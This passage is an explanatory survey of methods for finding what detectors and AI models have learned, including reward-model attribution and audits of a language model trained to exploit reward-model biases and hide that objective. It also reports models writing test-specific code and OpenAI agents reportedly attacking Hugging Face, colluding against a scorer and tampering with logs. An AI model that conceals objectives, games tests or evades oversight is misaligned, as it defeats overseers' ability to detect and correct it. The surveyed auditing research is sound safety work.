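B scores 2.5 points more than A, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 92% chance of being preferred. B loses 2 points on correctness but gains 4.5 on length. The cooking feature is strongly active in both answers but contributes nothing to the scores, because its dot product is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. An investigator who looked only at activations would overestimate its importance.

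In practice the sum never reproduces the activity exactly, and the part left over may also affect the score. The labels can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues describe one feature as "calculations and programming", but two of the three texts they print for it end with a boxed final answer, the usual format for mathematical solutions, so the feature might respond partly to the box.

### Layers between a feature and the score

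Apart from the part left over, the formula accounts for the whole score only when the autoencoder reads the activity immediately before the score. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. A feature from a middle layer therefore affects the score directly, as part of the total, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. The dot product measures only the direct effect.

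In the example, suppose that a later layer detects length and adds (−1, 0) for each unit of it. The direct contribution of length is still 3 points per unit, but the later layer subtracts 3 points per unit, so removing the feature would not change the score. Conversely, the cooking feature's direct contribution is zero, but it would affect the score if a later layer applied different standards to recipes.

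Nadaf measured how well direct contributions predict effects, using whole model components instead of autoencoder features. Skywork and ArmoRM each have 64 components, two in each of 32 layers. He first calculated each component's direct contribution to the score. He then replaced its activity during the preferred answer with its activity during the other answer and recorded the change in score, a technique called activation patching. The rank correlation between contributions and effects, which would be close to 1 if contributions predicted effects, averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

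On one Skywork pair, the largest direct contributions came from the last three layers, while the largest effects came from the first two. Large early effects are expected, because every later layer works on the early layers' output. Nadaf proposes that the late effects are small because when one late component changes, others compensate. But the component with the largest contribution was in the final layer, so no later layer could compensate for it. It may have contributed about the same amount to both answers, so that swapping one contribution for the other made little difference. The averages are imprecise, because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers and there were only three pairs for each model. They are still a good reason not to treat a direct contribution as a measure of what would happen if the feature changed.

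Nadaf also looked for directions in the activity that correspond to six concepts. In Skywork, all six pointed partly towards higher reward. Two of them, confidence and hedging, are near opposites, yet their cosines with the reward direction were almost the same, at 0.261 and 0.245 (1 would be perfect alignment). The method may have picked up something that the two sets of examples shared, rather than the concepts themselves. In the test with written pairs, Skywork had given the confident versions lower scores.

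Nadaf's library includes tools for training sparse autoencoders on reward models, but he has not yet used them for this purpose. He suggests that a few features may account for most of the score, though this is untested. He also proposes an index of how well a set of tests covers each aspect of quality. It might predict, before any training, which aspect a chatbot would learn to neglect, but this is also untested.

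Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of later layers by building a different kind of reward model. They cut a language model off halfway through its layers, attached a sparse autoencoder there and calculated the score directly from its features. Each feature's contribution is therefore exact, and changing its weight changes the score by a known amount. The reward training also altered the layers below the autoencoder, which could change what a feature responds to, so they sensibly labelled the features after training. However, their method doesn't explain an existing reward model that someone wants to check.

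### Features that stand out on known exploits

Developers are especially interested in features that raise the score of bad answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for them using labelled examples of exploits, which are answers that earned a high reward without deserving it.

One method is for cases where the reward model is unavailable but a chatbot trained on it is available. It trains a new network to pick out the chatbot's answer when it is mixed with four answers that the chatbot gave to the same question before the reward training. To succeed, the network has to give high scores to whatever the reward training encouraged. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the network's scores and the reward model's was 0.81 to 0.89.

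A sparse autoencoder then divides the new scores among features, just before the final step, so no later layers intervene. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate:

(average contribution on exploits − average contribution on all answers) / standard deviation on all answers

The method flags a feature if the result is above 2 and the feature's average contribution on exploits is positive. The comparison with all answers matters because a feature such as helpfulness may contribute a lot to every good score. When the exploits were needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which a language model labelled as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. When the exploits were refusals of harmless requests, it flagged 19, including refusal phrases and hedging.

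The combined contribution of the flagged features distinguished exploits from other answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. The original reward reached 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules, such as counting words, reached 0.58 to 0.79. The abstract also gives a precision above 90%, but that figure doesn't appear in the detailed results.

These results are weaker evidence about the original reward model than they may appear. The new network is a surrogate, like the one Guest and colleagues trained to copy their cancer-detecting dogs. It can match most of the original model's scores while using different features that correlate with the ones the original uses. Beigi and colleagues say their method found the features without anyone specifying what to look for, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits, and someone has to recognise an exploit to label it. A feature can also stand out just because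 it is typical of the examples. Any collection of overlong answers will activate features for elaboration, whether or not those features caused the high scores.

Beigi and colleagues ran a partial causal test by training the chatbots further with a reward that penalised the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This did better than five existing remedies, but they did not compare it with penalising the same number of randomly chosen features. Song and colleagues flagged features in a similar way in their models of mathematical steps. They also altered random features and report that this had little effect.

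### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring texts may reflect something much simpler than quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in their own work in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. Hoping to find features of good reasoning, they ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions through an ordinary language model and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's activity.

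With all the features included, the silhouette score for the two groups was 0.005. This score is near 0 for groups that overlap and 1 for groups that are perfectly distinct. A subset of the features scored 0.79, but those features were chosen because they separated the groups, and the separation was measured on the same solutions used to choose them.

Nagilla and colleagues then compared the surface features of the two groups. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the reasoning section was properly closed in 100% and 83%, respectively. A classifier given only these three properties separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and one given only length reached 0.60. They conclude that most of what looked like a signal of good reasoning was solution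 completeness, meaning that the model had produced a finished, well-formed answer.

The conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't fully establish "most". The 0.70 has an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.20. A classifier that used all the words in the solutions reached 0.84, and removing digits and the words that mark a final answer lowered this only to 0.83. So the three properties are enough to separate the solutions moderately well, but good separation doesn't require them. The remaining separation could come from other signs of a finished solution, differences in subject matter or actual differences in reasoning. Comparing only finished solutions of similar length would help to decide between these explanations.

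The study examined texts that had been sorted by a reward, but it applied the autoencoder to the activity of a language model, not a reward model, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses completeness. It does show that a feature's name can be a poor guide to what the feature responds to without a check of this kind. Anyone who finds a "reasoning" feature in a reward model could first test it on complete solutions with faulty reasoning and on sound solutions that stop before the final line.

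### What a policy learns from the score

A reward model's favourite answer may never appear in the chatbot it trains. The chatbot's policy, its rule for producing text, starts from an existing language model, and training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from it. If training fully succeeded, the new probability of each answer would be:

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

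Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small bias towards something common can change a chatbot's behaviour more than a large bias towards something rare. Suppose that β is 1 and that the language model gives a strange answer once in a million times. If that answer scores 5 points more than all the others, it becomes about 150 times as common, which is still only once in about 7,000. If instead half of the model's answers are long and length earns one extra point, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 73%.

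The formula predicts that the policy would usually give the strange answer if the penalty were much weaker. Real training might still miss that answer, because a policy that never produces an answer never receives the reward for it. Christian and colleagues found that when trained language models were given their question about the greatest thing ever, the most probable first words were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A", not the words that reward models scored highest. They caution that other wordings of the question might have produced a closer match.

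A policy's behaviour also doesn't reveal exactly which features its reward model used. When Beigi and colleagues trained new policies on their reconstructed scores, a language model acting as judge preferred the new policies' answers to the originals' 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The policies were nearly interchangeable even though the reconstructed scores did not perfectly match the original ones.

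A policy can also learn a proxy that its reward model doesn't use. The CoinRun agents received points only for the coin but learned to run right. Similarly, a reward model might score correctness accurately while the policy learns a confident style that happened to accompany its correct answers. An investigator therefore has to test the policy separately. Researchers have trained a language model to exploit reward-model biases so that others could try to discover what it had learned.

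## A language model with a planted objective: testing the methods against a known answer

Someone who works out what a dog or a chatbot has learned usually can't look up the right answer. To test their methods against a known answer, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was trained to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how four teams who didn't know about the objective investigated the model.

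### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote documents, such as company memos and paper abstracts, that treated these biases as fact. Many cited an Oxford study that doesn't exist. Training Haiku on these documents taught it about the biases without leading it to exploit them.

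Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. They first trained it on sample answers that exploited these biases, leaving out any answer where one of the other five could have applied. Then they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had the 47 biases.

One of the 47 claimed biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that errors in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour. Rewarding the model for exploiting this bias taught it to conceal its objective. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked questions designed to expose it.

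### Habits or an objective

After this training, the model could have learned either 47 separate habits or one general rule of doing whatever reward models score highly. Every rewarded behaviour fitted both explanations, but the five unrewarded biases could distinguish them, because only the general rule would lead the model to exploit those biases.

For each bias, the researchers calculated how often the model applied it in answers where it could have. For the five probes, this rate stayed about the same after the model trained on the documents, but rose substantially when the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting the other 47 biases.

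The model might still have become more likely to do anything its documents described, so a second test used biases that were new to it. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of computer code, and asked about a different article. They then checked whether the answer contained a needless code block. Because the model might follow any preference it read about, they repeated the test with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, and subtracted the resulting rate from the first. The difference was near zero before the reward training and rose during it.

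Versions of the model trained without the documents exploited the biases much less, so the information in the documents evidently mattered. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones outside its training. Under this definition, the model can have other objectives too, and it doesn't need to represent the objective internally.

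### Four teams

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million texts from the first stage of training, and about 450 of these (0.01%) were the invented documents. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

The teams first looked for anything concerning. They then had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five unrewarded biases, so the later training data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

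| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Result | Evidence that led to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | succeeded | a sparse-autoencoder feature |
| 2 | weights and training data | 11 | 31 | succeeded | odd behaviour, then a sparse-autoencoder feature |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | succeeded | names in the training data; the model's own statements |
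| 4 | prompts and answers only | more than 14 | more than 70 | failed | none |

The times for the first three teams run until they found the invented documents. Listing the biases was easy after that.

One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant that "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features it activated. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher found one that responded to reward-model biases. The texts that activated this feature most led the researcher to the invented documents.

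Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours. The team then found features that became active when the model abruptly showed one of these behaviours, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. When the team put the whole list into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

Team 3 used prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team's opening made the answer look like a private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study, and it planned to search the training data for them. Just before it did, it found one of the documents by luck. The document shared an invented person's name with the reward-training data, because language models tend to reuse the same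 few names. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model separately. But the game doesn't isolate the value of access, because the teams also differed in size and background, and Team 3 never used the weights it had.

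### A feature or a search engine

All three successful teams found the decisive evidence in the same training documents, and they used other evidence to decide where to look. Marks and colleagues later tested whether Team 1 had needed a sparse autoencoder. They used a small, unrelated language model to search the data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th in the results. The search didn't use the model under investigation, so it can't have revealed anything hidden inside that model. Team 1's feature may have been active just because the sentence was about AI behaving badly.

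Other results are better evidence that the features revealed something about the model. When the text was only a recipe containing chocolate, searching for similar documents usually failed, but the sparse autoencoder still found features for reward-model biases. In 100 ordinary conversations, two such features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. The model's activity therefore contained information about reward-model biases even in conversations unrelated to them.

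To test whether the model also used this information, the researchers strengthened and weakened individual features and measured how much more or less likely the odd behaviour became. The bias features had unusually large effects. For some biases, however, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also already knew the answer, so they can't say whether a team without that knowledge would have chosen the same settings.

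### The model's own statements

A model that conceals its objective in ordinary conversation may still reveal it in other kinds of text. With Team 3's prefilled opening, 11% of the model's answers mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16% described specific biases that it exploited. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The user's turns revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of 900 conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant's replies. When the model continued a plain narrative about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of 500 continuations revealed such information.

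Such statements gave Team 3 a valuable lead, but they are weak evidence of why the model behaves as it does. The model had trained on documents about the biases and could have been repeating their content. It mentioned the biases in 2.4% of 500 texts generated from an empty prompt, even though it had no behaviour to explain.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty more directly. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, on the same documents. They then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the one that exploited more biases, and finally to conceal its objective. The model also learned to exploit five biases left out of the pairs. Before the concealment training, it mentioned reward models both when it wrote the user's turns and when it continued a narrative. So did a version trained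 only on the documents, which exploited the biases less. A model can therefore talk about reward-model biases without having learned to pursue them.

After the concealment training, both techniques almost always failed. The success rate with narratives clearly fell from the 11.4% that Marks and colleagues got, but the rate with the user's turns may not have changed. The researchers ran each test 100 times, and a technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing in all 100 attempts.

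### A feature in the replication

When the outside tests failed, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary Llama. They inspected the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them was active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, so the model seemed to have linked its odd behaviours to what it had learned about reward models.

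Their summary describes this feature as related to reinforcement learning. In ordinary Llama, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and only some of that text concerns machine learning. An auditor who judged the feature by that text might well have overlooked it. The researchers recognised its importance by comparing it with a list of biases they already had. They didn't run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team discover the objective. They also don't report changing the feature to see whether the model stopped exploiting the biases.

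### Fifty-six models to audit

It is hard to compare many tools using human teams, because a person who has learned the answer can't play the game again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent that could question a model and use various tools. The 14 behaviours they planted in versions of Llama 3.3 included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests.

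They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then discouraged disclosure, either by training the model on good examples of concealment or, more strongly, by also penalising admissions. Combining these methods gave four models for each behaviour and 56 altogether. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

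| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are versions of techniques that Marks and colleagues had studied. In these versions, a helper, another language model, wrote a varied set of prompts for each technique and returned all the results. Without the helper, the techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain-text continuation without a helper, it never did.

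Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped only with some models. On models trained with documents and milder concealment, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with stronger concealment, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. On the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment, no tool of any kind beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

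Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the agent's successes on that model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, while prefilling with a helper reached 15 in 16. The model was also one of the 12 used to develop the tools, so its results may overstate how well they work.

A useful clue didn't always lead the agent to the answer. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

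Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent. To steer a model, the researchers added to its activity the average difference in activity between honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

AuditBench is also easier than the original game in one respect, because the agent only has to identify what the model does, whereas the human teams had to explain why. A model that flatters its users may have learned to please users, to please reward models or just to write compliments, and reporting the flattery doesn't show which.

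### Turning internal activity into sentences

A newer tool produces a description of a model's activity in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under investigation. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activity at one point in a text, h, and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. If its attempt is ĥ, and h̄ is the average activity over many texts, the score is:

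score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always answering with the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The formula does not require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

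They then had an agent audit Marks and colleagues' model without access to its training data. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the agent found the hidden objective 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them. In a typical success, the agent got the model to behave oddly, then read descriptions that identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

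An improvement from under 3% is impressive for such a hard task, but the auditors had help that others would lack. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had located a reward-model-bias feature. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already been trained on the invented documents about the Oxford study. It could have reproduced the study from that training when the activity contained something only vaguely related. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out the model's hidden knowledge, which fits whether the verbalizer decoded the study from the activity or drew it from its own training.

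Training data was still useful when the agent knew where to look. Agents did better with only the first-stage training data than with all of it. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause of misbehaviour, and missed the documents in the first stage.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

The descriptions often contain false statements, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that true statements were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring words. They could check these statements against the text the model had read, but this check doesn't work for statements about why the model did something.

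*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstruction score can't do this checking either. Suppose a description says that some activity accompanies words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the activity. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. The score depends on whether the description picks out the right activity, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activity does.

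Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the text. False claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if closeness rather than truth raises the score.

Experiments that change the activity are stronger evidence. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and a description of its activity suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time.

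In another case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the model's activity produced odd answers more often than a random change to the activity did.

Šekrst and Geld accept that this activity affects the answer, but they point out that the activity could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. All three would respond to the edit the same way. They recommend reporting what a description identifies separately from what it explains, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

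They see the same weakness in a model's written reasoning. In research they review, cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors often left the answer unchanged, and models followed hints that they never mentioned in their reasoning. Written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer, so its effect has to be tested in each case. The picture-scoring models that Li and colleagues studied, for example, followed reasoning taken from a different photograph.

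People's explanations can be just as unreliable. In a choice blindness experiment that Šekrst and Geld also describe, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choices.

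### An attack with no known answer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

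The agents' actions support this. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had developed within four hours a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that already had a cheat would have needed the answers less than they needed a way past the scorer.

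The written record is extensive but not wholly reliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the total at more than 70,000 messages and reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Messages that agents used to coordinate the attack are probably better evidence than explanations requested afterwards, because other agents acted on them. But nobody had planted a motive, so METR's conclusion can't be checked against a known answer. One way to test it would be to repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation, giving some agents the scorer's code and others the answers. If METR is right, the code should reduce attacks more than the answers do.

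### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* acknowledges that narrow additional training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training could be more spread out. Marks and colleagues accept that their invented documents, which stated the biases outright, may have made the game too easy for teams with the data. The CoinRun agents learned to run right without any document stating that goal, so a search of their training data would have found nothing comparable.

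Results from AuditBench support the objection. With the same milder concealment, the internal tools averaged 46.9% on models trained with documents and about 34% on models trained with demonstrations. If stating a behaviour in words makes it easier to find, success on document-trained models is weak evidence that the tools would find behaviours nobody has described.

Planted objectives may be harder to find in another way, however, because the researchers trained their models to conceal what they had learned. A model that has picked up an ordinary proxy, such as a preference for long answers, may have had no such training, and a team could perhaps find that preference by comparing a few answers.

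The best reply to the objection is that researchers can score a method only if they know the answer. Tests on planted image features showed that some heatmaps gave false alarms, and tests on planted behaviours showed that honesty steering produced false confessions. If the researchers hadn't known what was in the models, they might have counted those confessions as discoveries. The scores are most informative about models trained like the ones tested, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained by several methods.

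Planting a behaviour doesn't give researchers a complete list of the model's quirks either. Llama 3.3 already had some before they planted any, and an agent that correctly reported one of those would get no credit.

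## Why the methods weaken as inputs and features multiply

With only two features, presenting each alone is enough to tell the four simple rules apart. The urine that Guest and colleagues analysed gave off more than 1,157 compounds. With that many candidates, the number of probes needed depends almost entirely on what the investigator can safely assume about the detector.

### From eleven probes to a million

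Suppose exactly one of 1,157 compounds is enough to make a dog respond, no other compound masks it, the dog never makes a mistake, and a chemist can prepare any mixture. The investigator presents half of the compounds together, and the dog's response shows which half contains the right one. Repeating this with that half finds the compound in at most 11 probes, because 11 halvings can separate up to 2,048 candidates.

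The dog's mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all 11 will be right only 31% of the time. If the errors are independent, presenting each mixture five times, 55 probes in total, and taking the majority answer raises this to 91%.

Halving fails if the response is configural, meaning that the dog needs two compounds together. The first split has about an even chance of separating them, and then the dog ignores both halves. Testing every pair by itself takes 668,746 probes, but if extra compounds never suppress the response, another search takes at most 22. The investigator puts the compounds in a fixed order and uses halving to find how many, counting from the first, must be present before the dog responds. The last one added belongs to the pair, and a similar search finds its partner. But if other compounds can mask the pair, a mixture of 500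 that gets no response doesn't rule out any of the pairs in it.

The dog might also respond only when three compounds are present together, and there are about 257 million sets of three. In the worst case, adding any compound to a mixture might create or abolish the response, so the result for one mixture can't be used to predict the result for another. Even 20 components form 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one, and each needs its own probe. A dog that sniffed one mixture a minute for eight hours a day would take about six years to get through them. If each component can be absent, faint or strong, there are about 3.5 billion possible mixtures.

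These totals apply when we assume nothing about the detector, and real detectors may be much simpler. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's output usually depends on a small number of combinations, each involving only a few words. They give the example of "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. Methods that score words individually mark both as positive and miss the interaction. Earlier methods for finding interactions tried every combination up to a chosen size, and could handle about 20 words or other input features. SPEX masks carefully chosen sets of words, works out which combinations explain the changes in output, and can handle about 1,000.

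With 100 features and combinations of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider on the order of ten billion combinations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When a combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, removing one feature from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time.

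The savings disappear if the detector lacks these regularities. Suppose an investigator masks features at random, each half of the time. If the detector responds only when T and P are both present, revealing T raises the response rate from 0 to 50%, which is a useful clue. If it responds to T or to P but not to the two together, the rate is 50% whether or not T is visible, so a search that builds on the effects of single features finds no effect to build on. A detector that responds only when 20 components are all present also gives almost no clue, because random masks leave all 20 in place only about once in a million probes. The evidence for simplicity comes from language and image models, and nobody has shown that dogs' responses to complex odours are equally simple.

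### Patterns that predict the answer but have no name

A search also needs a list of candidates, and a network may use patterns that nobody would think of listing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, and the feature scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, its usefulness is:

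usefulness = average of (label × feature value)

A feature is useful but non-robust if this average is clearly above zero for ordinary pictures and falls below zero when an adversary can slightly change every picture. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network gave it a different label, then relabeled the picture to match. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog a cat. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary ones with the correct labels.

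| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks in the last row reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. They must have learned from the faint alterations, because a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call dogs cats and would have got ordinary pictures wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

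Later work qualifies this conclusion. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are closely connected to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look in isolation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use predictive patterns from those that exploit a weakness in one network's weights. An investigator who finds a tiny change that changes a classifier's answer may therefore not have found a learned feature. Training a new network on the altered pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two cases. If the new network learns to classify ordinary pictures, the alterations contained predictive patterns.

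An investigator can also test a pattern without naming it, by adding it to new pictures at several strengths and recording the output. This shows whether the network uses the pattern, but not where else the pattern might occur or when it will stop predicting the right answer. A network that uses a pattern people can't name isn't necessarily faulty. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that such features are useful for labelling natural data, and asks whether people would use them if they could recognise them. Police forces already rely on features that people can't perceive when they use dogs to detect them.

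### Three colours in two units

A network with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit, which makes it harder to find features by looking inside the network. Superposition is one way for features to share units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two dimensions.

One arrangement gives each colour a direction, with equal angles between the directions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), where the two numbers are the activities of the two units. The network adds the directions of the colours present. To read a colour back, it takes the dot product of the units' activities with that colour's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

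| Colours present | Activity of the two units | Red read back | Green read back | Blue read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one colour is present. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. Three cancel out, so the activity is the same as for no colour. A network can tolerate this if its features seldom occur together.

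The first unit's activity changes for every colour, so it can't be attributed to any single one. Suppose an investigator tries to remove red by setting that unit to zero while the network is looking at something green. The activity becomes (0, 0.87), and the network's output for green is 0.75 instead of 1. The investigator might conclude that the response to green depends partly on red, although no red was present.

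*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated such arrangements in small trained networks, where features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that overlapping features may also help to explain why tiny changes fool a network, since small pushes along many overlapping directions can add up. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and vice versa. In a real image classifier, they tested only whether training it to resist tiny changes affected its superposition, and found that it did. The evidence that superposition makes real networks vulnerable is therefore still indirect.

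The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to recover a separate direction for each feature. Whether this can work depends on how many features share the network's units. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear calculation to recover every possible combination of active features, the number of units must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A nonlinear calculation can suppress small amounts of interference when few features are active, but it also shrinks the values it recovers. Some features don't lie along a single direction, and a method that looks for one direction per feature may split them up.

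### Probes unlike anything in training

Deleting part of an input also introduces something unfamiliar. If a grey square covers the copyright tag in a photograph, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may lower its score for "horse" because of the square itself rather than the loss of the tag. Taking one compound out of an explosive's vapour creates an odour that no explosive has. If a dog ignores it, the missing compound may have been necessary, or the mixture may smell unlike anything the dog has been given food for finding.

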